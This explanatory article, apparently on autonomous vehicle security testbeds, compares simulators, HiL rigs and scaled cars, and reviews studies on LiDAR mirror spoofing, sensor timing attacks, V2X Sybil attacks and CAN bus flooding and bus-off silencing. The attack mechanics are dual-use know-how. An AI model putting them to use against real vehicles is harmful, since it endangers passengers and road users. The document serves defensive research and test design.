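# Simulators and Hardware-in-the-Loop Testbeds for Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity: What They Can Validate and Where They Mislead

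## What is an autonomous vehicle security testbed, and what does it test?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software, instead of a human driver, steers, accelerates and brakes. A security testbed for one is a set of simulated or real parts on which engineers try out attacks and record the effects. It may be a program on one workstation, a bench of vehicle electronics, a few model cars on a laboratory floor or a full-size car on a closed track.

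The main reason to build a testbed is to avoid the safety and economic risks of security tests on a real vehicle, which Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2021) noted in *Automotive Cybersecurity Testing*, their survey of seven automotive testbeds from 2012 to 2019. Security testing has also become more pressing. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, reported in September that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla were all expanding their driverless taxi services. That month Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told 林 (2026), in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客*, that hacking was the biggest risk for such taxis, though they were generally safer than human drivers.

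### One braking decision

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi records the scene with cameras and with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 frames a second and a LiDAR 10 to 20, according to Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Because these rates differ, each sensor timestamps its data, and the software pairs the images and scans with the closest timestamps.

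The paired data then pass through the driving stack, the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of the AI in such vehicles, describes the usual parts of the stack. Perception detects the pedestrian and tracks their movement from frame to frame. Localization estimates the taxi's position. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be a moment later, and planning picks a trajectory, in this case a stop short of the crossing. Control converts that trajectory into a braking command. Some designs replace several of these parts with one learned model, but the stack still outputs a command.

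The command then has to reach the brakes. A modern vehicle contains many electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run a function such as braking or steering. Many of them share a message bus, the controller area network (CAN). Newer vehicles add a faster Ethernet backbone, with gateways that pass messages between the networks (Kordi, Fortier and Miled, 2026, *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*). The brake ECU receives the command and applies the brakes. The taxi slows, the cameras record a slightly different scene, and the cycle starts again.

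An attacker can enter this chain before any electronics are involved, by changing the physical scene. Kordi and colleagues cite an experiment in which markings on road signs caused image classifiers to misread the signs, although the cameras worked normally. At the next stage, the attacker can interfere with the signal that a sensor receives, for instance with counterfeit satellite-navigation signals that shift the taxi's estimate of its position. The attacker can also reach the driving software through a tampered update or a component from a compromised supplier.

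The in-vehicle network is an older target. CAN has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so a device with access to the bus can send false ones. Early experiments on real cars showed that an attacker on the internal network could engage or disable the brakes. Two more entry points lie outside the vehicle. One is the radio messages that cars exchange with each other and with roadside equipment, since a false obstacle warning can make a car brake unnecessarily. The other is the manufacturer's or operator's servers, because a single server may communicate with a very large number of cars. Kordi and colleagues recount that in 2024, security researchers found flaws in Kia's connected-car service that let them send commands to vehicles remotely. Testbeds have begun to include the connection between car and server. *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (2026) describes a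 model car that communicates with a simulated control center on a server in France while an attacker intercepts and alters their messages.

Research has covered these entry points unevenly. In the papers through 2021 that Shen and colleagues collected, more than 86% of the work targeted perception, and none studied prediction or planning.

### What the attacker can do, and what the testbed reproduces

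A security test needs a threat model, which states the access, knowledge and powers that the testers assume the attacker has. Shahriar and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has already reached the in-vehicle network through a diagnostic port, a remote flaw or a part that someone tampered with at the factory. The attacker can then disturb the clock that the sensors share, falsify the timestamps on sensor data, or pose as a sensor and resend old data. The attacker never alters the content of an image or a scan.

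An attack model is the simplified rule a testbed uses to reproduce the effect of an attack. In most of the measurements by Shahriar and colleagues, the rule only delays the camera or LiDAR stream by one to five frames. Producing these measurements didn't require breaking into a network, so they show how much harm a delay does but not how hard it would be to cause one in a car. A separate experiment on real network equipment addressed part of that question.

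Where testers measure the harm matters just as much. A component-level result is measured at a single part of the driving stack, such as the share of frames in which perception misses the pedestrian. A system-level result is measured in the vehicle's driving, such as a collision or a missed stop. Shen and colleagues give two reasons not to infer one from the other. First, an attack that works by changing pixels in a computer file may be impossible to reproduce on a real road. Second, a missed detection may have no consequence, because the object is still far away or because the tracking software carries it over from earlier frames, so a taxi that fails to detect the pedestrian for a frame or two may still stop in time.

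### Types of testbed

Engineers usually classify testbeds by how much of the chain from the scene around the vehicle to its brakes is physical rather than simulated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of how simulated and real tests of automated driving differ, and the common terms for these classes appear throughout that literature.

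In software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing, the driving software runs against a simulated vehicle and a simulated world. The world often comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that appears in the mapping more often than any other. In hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing, real vehicle computers run against simulated inputs in real time, so the simulator has to deliver each input when a moving car would. In vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing, a real vehicle moves while its driving software receives wholly or partly simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, a closely related method, engineers insert virtual objects into a real vehicle's live sensor data, so that a car on an empty track brakes for a pedestrian who exists only in software.

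Scaled model cars physically move and sense their surroundings. The tests in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used the QCar, a commercial model with four cameras, a LiDAR, a depth camera and an onboard computer. The attacks included blinding the depth camera with a laser and altering the files of the object-detection software. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that physical operation at small scale does not by itself show that a result transfers to a full-size vehicle. Testing on full-size vehicles removes that doubt but brings back much of the cost and danger that testbeds are meant to avoid, so engineers keep these vehicles on closed tracks and use them sparingly.

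Tests on all of these types of testbed also differ in whether they are closed loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. Replaying recorded footage is not closed loop, because the next image is the same even if the software decides to brake. A replay can therefore support a component-level result, but demonstrating a collision or a missed stop requires a closed loop.

### Six parts, each real or simulated

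These type names are convenient, but they tell a reader less than they seem to. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that a label such as HiL does not fix which parts of a test were real, and they describe each testbed by six parts instead:

- scenario: the road and the conditions on it, such as weather and light
- actors: other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave
- perception: the sensing, and the observations that the driving software receives
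- localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state
- actuation: steering, brakes and throttle, and the motion that results
- ECU/control: the driving software and the computers it runs on

Each part can be real, simulated, mixed (real and simulated elements in the same run) or absent from the test. The scheme also has finer grades, for example for content that engineers reconstruct from real measurements. The label "real" is easy to misread because it includes recordings. An image from a dataset counts as real even if there is no camera in the laboratory.

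Three recent testbeds, all described by their builders as hardware-in-the-loop, show why the longer description is useful. Only one was used to test an attack. In that one, Shahriar and colleagues built a small network of automotive Ethernet equipment and replayed KITTI, a set of camera and LiDAR recordings from drives around Karlsruhe, through it. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected a CARLA simulation to the kind of embedded computer that can run a driving stack. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) drove small robots around a laboratory while feeding them sensor data from a virtual city.

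| Part | Shahriar and colleagues | Yuan and Kurdahi | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Real, recorded: KITTI streets | Simulated: CARLA | Simulated: a CARLA city scaled to the laboratory floor |
| Actors | Real, recorded: KITTI traffic | Simulated: CARLA traffic | Mixed: small robots and virtual cars |
| Perception | Real, recorded: KITTI images and LiDAR scans | Simulated: CARLA camera streams | Mixed: virtual cameras and LiDAR, real motion sensors |
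| Localization | Absent | Simulated: the car's position exists only in CARLA | Real: motion-capture cameras in the room track the robots |
| Actuation | Absent | Simulated: CARLA vehicle physics | Real for the robots, at small scale |
| ECU/control | Real network, with Raspberry Pi computers in place of ECUs; no driving control | Real: an NVIDIA Jetson computer runs the driving stack | Real for the robots: each computes its own commands |
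| Closed loop | No | Yes | Yes |

These differences determine what each testbed can detect. The Ethernet network can reveal whether a false clock upsets the pairing of camera and LiDAR messages on real switches and network interfaces. It cannot produce a collision because nothing on it drives, so Shahriar and colleagues used a simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving stack, for that. On Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, a simulated car can crash, and delays in the real computer can contribute. But an Ethernet cable connects the computer directly to the simulator, with no CAN bus or brake ECU in between, so the rig cannot test a forged brake message. The robots have real motors and wheels, but they drive using images from CARLA, so aiming a laser at one would be a poor test of a sensor attack.

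Other rigs fit the term even more loosely. The hardware in *AutoGuardX* (2025) consists of ECUs from major carmakers, radio equipment and a 5G emulator. The bench in *A Safety and Security Testbed for Assured Autonomy in Vehicles* (Appel, Oruganti and colleagues, 2020) accepts anything from a small embedded device to a real ECU. The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that this variety is normal. When they grouped the six parts into scene, sensing and control, 48 of the 235 studies simulated all three groups and only three used real content in all of them. The rest used many different combinations, 37 of which appeared in only one study each.

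### Why a low failure rate is not a defense

Much of this equipment comes from safety testing, which measures how often a vehicle fails in the conditions it is likely to meet. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometers on the road to show with statistical confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Simulation makes rare situations cheaper to collect.

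Security testing asks something else, because an adversary picks the conditions. The contrast is easy to write down. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the vehicle fails in condition $x$, and let $D(x)$ be how often that condition occurs in ordinary driving. Safety testing estimates an average, while security testing looks for a maximum:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x), \qquad R_{\text{security}} = \max_{x \in A} p(x)$$

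Here $A$ is the set of conditions that the attacker can bring about under the threat model. If a vehicle always fails in one of 10,000 equally common conditions and never fails in the others, its average failure rate is only 0.01%, but an attacker who can bring about that one condition succeeds every time. Restricting the conditions to $A$ can also favor the vehicle, because failures that no attacker can trigger count toward the safety figure but not the security figure.

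In the delay experiments, for example, Shahriar and colleagues tested MVXNet, which detects objects from combined camera and LiDAR data, and scored its detections out of 100. Its score for cars was 84.1 without delays. Delaying the camera stream made almost no difference, but delaying the LiDAR stream by a single frame cut the score to 9.7. A tester who delayed one of the two streams at random would record an average of about 47, nearly five times the score under the LiDAR delay that an informed attacker would choose. The most damaging delay also depends on the task. A model that tracks objects over time was more vulnerable to camera delays, and a three-frame delay lowered its tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. These are component-level results, so they show which stream an attacker would target but not whether a car would crash.

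For the same reason, fault injection cannot replace attack testing, even when the equipment is identical. Yuan and Kurdahi dropped camera frames at set rates to imitate a failing sensor connection, and counted how often the simulated car completed its maneuver. With 10% of frames missing, a modular driving stack completed about 89% of sharp turns but only 55% of overtaking maneuvers. These figures are useful for judging reliability, but they are not a lower limit on performance under attack, because an attacker who controlled the frames could wait for an overtaking maneuver and remove the ones that mattered most. Kordi and colleagues also warn experimenters to distinguish faults from deliberate attacks when interpreting such data.

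### Three claims that a test may support

People who report a security test may claim that a flaw exists, that an attack works under stated conditions, or that a vehicle resists an attack. These claims need different evidence, so a testbed can be adequate for one and useless for another.

One reproducible demonstration on the relevant part is enough to show that a flaw exists. On the Ethernet testbed of Shahriar and colleagues, an extra computer joined the network and took over as the source of the shared time, and the other computers followed it. This shows a weakness in the time protocol as they had configured it. The result holds even though the testbed used replayed street scenes and had no car.

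Researchers who claim that an attack works must specify much more: the threat model, the driving conditions, the measure of success and the number of attempts. If the claim is about dangerous driving, the measure must be system-level. When Shahriar and colleagues report collisions and sudden braking for no reason in Autoware, their claim applies only to that software in that simulator, with an attacker who can pose as a sensor. Such a claim may rest on what Lambertenghi and colleagues call a false alarm, a failure that appears in the testbed but would not occur in reality, perhaps because the simulated camera is cruder than a real one.

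Resistance is the hardest of the three to support, and one limit remains however good the equipment is. Herley (2016) pointed out in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no test can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A vehicle that withstands a hundred attacks may fail under the next one. The testbed can also create false confidence if its conditions are easier than real ones and hide a failure that a real vehicle would have. A negative result can support only the narrower claim that certain named attacks, by an attacker with certain capabilities, did not make this vehicle fail in the tested conditions.

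Even a mathematical proof needs that qualification. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, produced a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The Spectre attack, which leaks data through the way processors execute instructions ahead of time, still affected seL4. The proof was correct, but its model of the processor did not include that behavior.

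## How is an attack reproduced in a simulator?

Software-in-the-loop testing uses no physical road, sensor or brake, so a tester can reproduce an attack only by changing data or code. The point in the simulation where the tester makes the change determines what it represents.

### One tick

A driving simulator advances in small time steps called ticks. In the example of the driverless taxi and the pedestrian, now run in CARLA, there are ten ticks per simulated second. At the start of each tick, the simulator holds the world state: the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, the weather, the light and the time. From this it computes what each sensor would record. For a camera, the graphics engine draws the scene from the camera's position on the taxi. For a LiDAR, the simulator traces rays outward from the sensor and returns a point wherever a ray hits a surface.

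A program called the bridge then converts the images and points into the message format that the driving stack expects, often that of ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for passing messages between robot programs. The driving stack processes the messages as it would in a car and outputs a control command, such as half braking with the wheels straight. The bridge passes the command back to the vehicle model, a set of equations for the car's motion, which calculates how far the taxi travels and how much it slows in the next tenth of a second. The simulator updates the world state and the next tick begins.

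CARLA can keep ticking at its own pace or, in synchronous mode, wait for a signal before each tick. Waiting makes runs easier to repeat, and CARLA's physics became fully deterministic in this mode in 2021, according to the project's blog post *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021). Waiting can also hide a failure. If an attack overloads the computer and delays perception by half a second, a real taxi at 30 km/h would travel about four meters during the delay, but a simulated taxi wouldn't move if the simulator is waiting for the driving stack.

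### Three places to insert an attack

Besides surveying the field, Shen and colleagues built PASS, a platform that lets researchers run different attacks in the same loop and score them the same way. It has six modules: the driving stack, the simulated car and its surroundings, the bridge, the attacks, the defenses, and the calculation of results. Attacks can enter through three interfaces.

The physical-world interface loads 2D or 3D objects into the scene at any position. A tester can put an altered stop sign at a junction, and the simulator renders it with the rest of the scene, so distance, viewing angle and light affect how it appears in the camera image. The test assumes that the attacker has made the object and placed it there, that no one has removed it, and that a printed sign would look like the image file.

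The sensor interface works in the bridge, where a function supplied by the tester alters sensor data on its way to the driving stack, for example by blurring an image or adding points to a LiDAR scan. Because this bypasses the sensor, the test assumes that the attacker's signal has reached the sensor of a moving car and had the intended effect. For laser attacks on LiDAR, this includes assuming that the attacker aimed and timed the laser correctly.

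Through the cyber-layer interface, a tester adds or replaces a component of the driving stack, such as by swapping the object detector for one with a hidden backdoor. This assumes the attacker already has code running in the car, and the test doesn't cover how it got there. The interface gives direct access to parts that are hard to reach from outside. A rogue program can send false data straight to the planner, whereas an attacker on the street would first have to stage a scene that fools the perception system.

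All three routes can look the same in the simulator. A taxi may drive through a stop sign because of a pattern on the sign, because a function in the bridge erased the sign from the image, or because someone replaced the detector. Only the first run is evidence about what an attacker could do with a printed pattern. A report that gives the collision rate but not where the attack was inserted therefore omits the information readers need most.

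### From physical attack to attack model

Inserting an attack in the bridge requires a model of the attack. Shen and colleagues collected several such models from earlier papers. One team shone light beams into a camera and reproduced the lens flare in digital images. Another used sound to disturb a camera's stabilizer and modeled the result as blur. A model of LiDAR spoofing consisted mainly of a limit on how many points the attacker could add to a scan, and a model of satellite-navigation spoofing let the attacker set the position to any value.

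These rules assume attackers with different abilities. The limit on added points reflects what equipment can do. Free choice of position is closer to a worst case. A car that copes with it should also cope with a weaker spoofer, but a crash in the simulator doesn't mean a real spoofer would succeed. Other researchers need to see the rule to check these assumptions, and only one of 12 papers on sensor attacks in the survey had released its attack code.

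Measuring the attack outdoors first gives a tester a better basis for the rule. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) measured mirror attacks outdoors, then applied the result in CARLA and then on a real car.

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, assuming the pulse traveled in a straight line. A mirror beside the road can reflect the pulse onto another surface, such as a wall or the side of the car, and the echo returns by the same route. The LiDAR then records a point behind the mirror, at the combined distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and from the mirror to the surface. With enough such points, the software may detect an obstacle where there is none.

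For the measurements, Yahia and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR past arrays of two, four and six mirror tiles, tilted at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The car approached from about 20 meters at 8 km/h. They then aligned each scan with one taken at the same position without the mirror and subtracted one from the other to isolate the phantom's points.

They fitted four formulas to these points: for the phantom's sideways position, its distance, the number of points in it and the probability that it appears at all. The inputs are the distance $d$ from LiDAR to mirror in meters, the tilt $\theta$ and the mirror area $A$ in square meters. With the published coefficients, the formula for the number of points is

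$$N = 2500\,A^{1.25}\,(\cos\theta)^{3.5}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-3)^2}{2\times 1.5^2}\right)$$

A larger mirror adds points, a steeper tilt removes them, and the count is highest at three meters and falls off on either side. The probability of appearance is a window with soft edges:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-15(d-d_{\min})}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{15(d-d_{\max})}}$$

The phantom almost always appears at distances between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ and almost never outside that range. Both limits depend on the mirror's tilt and size.

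During a simulated drive, the injection code repeatedly reads the positions of the LiDAR and the mirror from CARLA and computes $d$ and $\theta$. Each time, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number is below $P$, it scatters $N$ points around the predicted position and adds them to the scan before the driving software receives it. The random draw imitates the flicker of a weak reflection, but with edges this steep, it matters only in a strip about 40 centimeters wide at each end of the window. Elsewhere, the code adds the points either almost every time or almost never.

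The scenario was a T-junction with one car following another. As the first car approached at just over 25 km/h, the phantom appeared and the car braked to a standstill in about a second. The second car ran into it. Yahia and colleagues report the same outcome for all three mirror settings they list.

### How well the simulated mirror matches the real one

The formulas fit well on the drives that Yahia and colleagues used to derive them, but this doesn't show how well they would predict new drives. Across all settings, R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, was about 0.98 for the phantom's sideways position, 0.92 for its distance and 0.85 for the number of points.

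The point counts show a larger problem. The table compares the counts Yahia and colleagues report from their simulated runs with the values their published formula gives for the same settings.

| Mirror area, tilt and distance | Points in the simulated run | Points by the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 m², 30°, 4 m | about 200 | about 140 |
| 0.36 m², 45°, 5 m | about 55 | about 85 |
| 0.60 m², 60°, 7 m | about 25 | about 3 |

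The columns disagree, and for the smallest mirror neither value matches the parking-lot results. The two-tile array at 30 degrees never produced more than 25 points in a scan there, so the simulated phantom was about eight times as dense as the densest real one. Under the published coefficients, the phantom for this mirror also appears only between about 1.3 and 3.5 meters, which excludes the listed distance of 4 meters. The printed formula for sideways position contains the tangent of twice the tilt, which has no finite value at 45 degrees, one of the three angles tested. The code may handle these cases differently, but nobody could rebuild the attack model from the paper alone.

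The formulas depend on the car's position but not its speed, and all the measurements come from drives at 8 km/h. At that speed, a car takes about a second to cross the window for the smallest mirror, so a LiDAR that scans ten times a second gets about ten scans. At 25 km/h, it gets about three. Driving software that waits for several consistent detections before reacting could respond very differently at the two speeds.

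The road check removes part of this doubt. Yahia and colleagues let a Kia Soul drive itself toward the six-tile array, again at 8 km/h and with a safety driver on board. It ran Autoware.AI, the first generation of the Autoware stack. In every successful attack the car stopped for the phantom. At a tilt of 30 degrees it stopped late and abruptly, at 45 degrees partway into the turn, and at 60 degrees before the turn began. This order matches the fitted windows, which move farther from the mirror as the tilt increases. In separate drives under manual control, the software labeled the two-tile phantom as an unknown object and the six-tile phantom as a car with 74% confidence.

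There is good physical evidence that a large mirror can stop this car at walking pace or slightly faster. The rear-end collision happened only in CARLA, where the simulated car ran BehaviorAgent, a driver program that comes with CARLA, instead of Autoware. Whether a crash followed depended on the simple rule that controlled the car behind. No self-driving trial on the road used the smallest mirror, and its success in simulation depended on the phantom that was far too dense, so that result could easily be a false alarm.

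The simulation did not reproduce some of the mirror's effects. In the parking lot, a mirror in front of a traffic cone made the cone vanish from the LiDAR scan at every angle tried. The injection code only adds points, so it cannot make the cone disappear. It also scatters the points in a round cluster, whereas six real tiles produced a flat surface much like the side of a vehicle. A detector trained on vehicle shapes might respond differently to the two.

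### False messages between vehicles

An attack on vehicle communications needs a simulated radio network as well as a simulated road. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) joins three existing programs to provide both. CARLA provides the physical surroundings and the sensor data. SUMO, a traffic simulator, moves large numbers of vehicles along their routes. Artery, built on the network simulator OMNeT++, models the radio messages. The most important is the cooperative awareness message, which a vehicle uses to send its position and motion to others nearby.

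The three programs must stay synchronized. If the radio simulation ran 0.2 seconds ahead of CARLA, a car at 50 km/h would broadcast a position almost three meters from where its neighbors' sensors detected it, and a security test could wrongly flag the mismatch as a forged message. Artery therefore acts as the master clock and advances SUMO one step at a time. After each advance, a coordinating program copies the new vehicle positions from SUMO to CARLA, or from CARLA to SUMO if CARLA controls the vehicles. Artery then updates its list of vehicles and sends their messages, and the coordinating program stores the sensor data or passes it to other software through ROS 2. The next step begins only after these tasks are finished.

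Anagnostopoulos and colleagues built several communication attacks into this framework. In one, a vehicle broadcasts a false position or speed. In another, called a Sybil attack, a single attacker poses as many vehicles. The framework reproduces this by creating ghost senders in Artery, each with its own false position. Two more attacks imitate satellite-navigation spoofing. One adds a random error to a vehicle's position, and the other moves it somewhere else entirely.

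All of these rules skip the difficult part of an attack, which is getting false data accepted. The framework changes the reported position directly, without simulating a satellite signal or a receiver that might reject it. The tester can also create as many ghost vehicles as the test requires, while a real attacker would need credentials that other vehicles accept.

The paper reports no results for any of the communication attacks. It measures only attacks on LiDAR data, using five minutes of driving recorded in CARLA and SECOND, a program that detects objects in LiDAR scans. Moving points by up to 10 centimeters cut SECOND's detection score to 73% of its normal value. Removing the most important 1% of the points cut it to 92%, and adding 300 points cut it to 78%. The code selected these changes using the detector's internal calculations, which corresponds to an attacker who knows the model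 completely and can edit every scan. These results come from an open-loop test of a single component. The framework can simulate a Sybil attack together with traffic and sensors, but measuring how a car would drive under one would require connecting a driving stack that acts on the messages.

### What simulation does well

A simulator's clearest strength is that it can repeat a run. A tester can run the same approach to the same crossing with and without the attack, and attribute the difference to the attack. This is hardly possible outdoors, where the light and traffic change between runs. Repeating a run in a simulator still takes some care. Even when the physics is deterministic, the driving stack's programs can finish in a slightly different order each time, and a random trigger like the one in the mirror study repeats only if the tester fixes its starting value. The simulator also records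 exactly where every object is, so the tester can tell whether perception missed the pedestrian.

Because a simulated attack is easy to repeat, researchers can sweep it across many conditions. To try out PASS, Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop signs in 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. Only one attack made the car miss its stop, and it worked only at the lowest speed. A single demonstration at that speed would not have revealed this limit. On a test track, the same series would take days and require the right combinations of light and weather. However, a sweep does not test the attack model itself, because a model that gives the attacker too much power does so in every run.

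Simulation is also the obvious choice for reproducing crashes, like the rear-end collision in the mirror study. Shen and colleagues estimate that a research vehicle costs about $250,000, whereas many people can crash simulated vehicles at once. A contest at the DEF CON 29 hacking conference used an early version of PASS, and more than 100 teams attacked simulated cars.

### Which simulators are still maintained?

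Repeating a published test also requires a simulator that still runs, and this became a problem for PASS almost immediately. Its prototype used SVL, a simulator whose development LG suspended on January 1, 2022. LG planned no further releases or bug fixes, and promised to keep the simulator's cloud service running only until the end of June that year. The last version of SVL needs that service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation. LG left the simulator's source code online but had no plans to publish the code for the cloud service. Volunteers began a local replacement, *SORA SVL*, so that researchers could keep using the simulator. Anyone who wants to reproduce a study that used SVL now has to revive old software or rebuild the test in another simulator, where a different result may come from the change of simulator.

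CARLA, the main open alternative, is in active development and for a while had two parallel lines. MattRoweEAIF (2024) announced in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* that version 0.10.0 had moved to Unreal Engine 5.5, a newer graphics engine, with more realistic light and camera images. Version 0.9.16 followed nine months later with the older engine but several new functions, as MattRoweEAIF (2025) described in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*. It communicates with ROS 2 directly, which reduces delay. Because this removes the need for a separate bridge program, a tester who used to alter sensor data in the bridge has to do it elsewhere. In November 2026, TIER IV (2026), a Japanese company that develops Autoware, announced that it had contributed to built-in support for Autoware in CARLA 1.0.

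Security researchers should therefore state the exact version. Two graphics engines will not draw the pattern on an altered stop sign identically. Version 0.9.16 can also rebuild a real street from recorded sensor data, or pass CARLA's images through an AI model that changes the weather, buildings and light according to a text prompt. Both make the images more realistic, but a model that redraws the whole image may also change the attacker's pattern, so a tester would have to check that the pattern is still intact.

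The driving stacks are changing just as quickly. Autoware has its own simulator, AWSIM, which the Autoware Foundation made its default for end-to-end tests when TIER IV announced it. Autoware's documentation page *CARLA simulator* describes the connection to CARLA as actively maintained. On November 2, 2026, the Autoware Foundation released Autoware 2.0, with a new planning architecture and AI models that drive end to end. The Kia in the mirror study ran a much older version, so its abrupt stops don't show how the current software would behave.

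End-to-end models also remove some of the places where a tester can insert an attack. Autoware's documentation describes one that replaces perception, localization and planning with a single network, so there is no list of detected objects to falsify between the camera and the planned path. This network was trained in CARLA, so it may drive better there than on real streets, and testing it in CARLA could give false confidence.

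### Flaws in software that is absent

A simulation can reveal flaws only in code that is running. When researchers connect Autoware to CARLA, they run Autoware's actual code, so the test can show whether its planner accepts messages from any program. The same applies to the ROS 2 software that carries the messages, as long as the car uses the same version with the same settings. Most of the other software in a production car is missing from the simulation, so the test cannot reveal flaws in it.

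In a typical simulation, the driving stack sends the brake command to the vehicle model as a few numbers. Like Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, the simulation has no CAN bus or brake ECU, so it can't be used to test forged brake messages. A tester can set the brake value to zero and make the taxi hit the pedestrian, but this only shows the effect of losing the brakes.

Simulated radio messages also leave out part of the real system. Artery produces messages that follow the standard, and the framework passes their contents to the simulated cars. In a real car, a communication unit must first decode each message, and decoders are a common place for programming errors. The simulation has no such decoder, so it can't reproduce an attack in which a malformed message crashes the decoder or lets an attacker run code on it. It also can't reveal errors in the production operating system's permissions if the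 researcher's workstation runs a different operating system. Nor can it reveal flaws in the update process or in the manufacturer's servers, such as the ones that exposed Kia cars to remote commands.

A manufacturer can narrow this gap by running its production code on a workstation in place of an open driving stack. This would expose errors in the code's logic, but it might miss errors that depend on the vehicle's processor, memory or network timing, because the workstation's are different. A simulator can also mislead testers by producing flaws that the car doesn't have, since it includes software that no car contains. For example, an attacker might take over the taxi through a weakness in the bridge program, which is part of the testbed.

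## What does real hardware add to a security test?

A hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) rig restores some of what a simulation leaves out, because the brake ECU or the driving computer runs its own code on its own processor and communicates over real wires. Carmakers used such rigs to look for ordinary faults long before anyone used them for security. *Hardware-in-Loop Based Automotive Embedded Systems Cybersecurity Evaluation Testbed* (Oruganti, Appel and Ahmed, 2019) describes an early security version, intended to connect vehicle, traffic and network models to real controllers over CAN. The first attack was simple satellite-navigation spoofing on a virtual car.

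### The parts of a rig

Suppose engineers remove the brake ECU from the driverless taxi and put it on a bench as the unit under test. In the taxi, the ECU connects to wheel-speed sensors, brake valves, a power supply and a CAN bus, so the rig has to provide a plausible substitute for each.

Most of this comes from a real-time simulator, a computer that solves the equations for the taxi's motion in short fixed steps, often one millisecond long. In each step it reads the current that the ECU sends to the brake valves, calculates how much the wheels slow down, and outputs the matching wheel-speed signals. If it doesn't finish before the next step is due, the ECU receives signals that no car would produce, and the run is invalid.

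The brake ECU also needs messages from ECUs that are not on the bench, such as the one for steering. Without them it would record faults and might switch off some of its functions, so a program called a rest-bus simulation sends them at the right intervals. Outsiders find it hard to get the contents right because carmakers usually keep their CAN message definitions secret. *The Simple Complexity of Reverse Engineering a Vehicle CAN Bus* (2026) describes reconstructing these definitions for the powertrain of a 2024 Toyota Grand Highlander. The test can also miss part of the damage if the simulated steering ECU keeps sending perfect messages during an attack that would have disabled the real one.

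The attack node is another device on the bus, and its abilities should match those of the attacker in the threat model. *Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang et al., 2025) reviews 150 papers on CAN security and groups their attackers into three types. A "by-the-rules" attacker controls the software of an ECU but not its CAN controller, the circuit that enforces the protocol, so it can send only well-formed messages. A "bit-banger" bypasses that circuit and can put arbitrary bits on the bus. A "down-to-earther" has physical access and special equipment, and can also control the electrical signal. An ordinary CAN adapter reproduces only the by-the-rules attacker. A test that uses only such an adapter can't show that a system resists remote attackers in general, because on many common ECUs an attacker can become a bit-banger remotely.

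The last part is a monitor, which records the bus traffic, the ECU's outputs and the simulated taxi's motion. All three records need a common clock to show whether the brake pressure fell before or after the forged message. The monitor should also listen without acknowledging messages, as a normal CAN device does, because acknowledgments would change the bus being tested.

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attack tested on a rig of this kind, with a physical truck CAN bus connected to a simulated Scania. The attack pushed the simulated truck's speed as much as 7.7 km/h above normal without triggering the anomaly detector. Because the bus was real, the result is good evidence that the attack tolerates message timing and the rounding of values to fit into messages. How a real truck would have responded is less certain,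 since the truck was simulated.

### What happens on a CAN bus

A CAN bus is a pair of wires that carries every message to every ECU. Electrically, a 0 overrides a 1, so if two ECUs send different bits at the same moment, all of them read a 0. The protocol uses this to decide which message goes first. Each message begins with an identifier, and each sender compares the bits it sends with the bits it reads. An ECU that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops sending.

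For example, suppose the identifier of a brake message begins with 001 and that of a window message with 011. Both ECUs first send a 0. Then the window ECU sends a 1, reads the brake ECU's 0 and stops sending. The brake message continues undamaged, and the window ECU tries again when the bus is free. This procedure, called arbitration, gives the lowest identifier the highest priority.

Arbitration takes place only at the start of a message, so even the most urgent message has to wait for one that is already being sent. A full classic CAN message in the standard format carries eight bytes of data and is about 110 to 135 bits long, which takes roughly a quarter of a millisecond to send at 500,000 bits per second, a common speed. If eight messages with higher priority are also waiting, the delay grows by about two milliseconds. At that speed the bus can carry only about 4,000 full messages a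 second, and an attacker who fills it with high-priority messages can keep the others off it.

CAN controllers also count errors, adding 8 to a counter for each failed transmission. When the counter passes 127, the ECU has to follow stricter rules, and when it passes 255, the ECU stops communicating, a state known as bus-off. Starting from zero, 32 failures in a row are enough to reach bus-off. The rule is meant to remove broken ECUs from the bus, but an attacker who can make a healthy ECU's messages fail can use it to silence that ECU.

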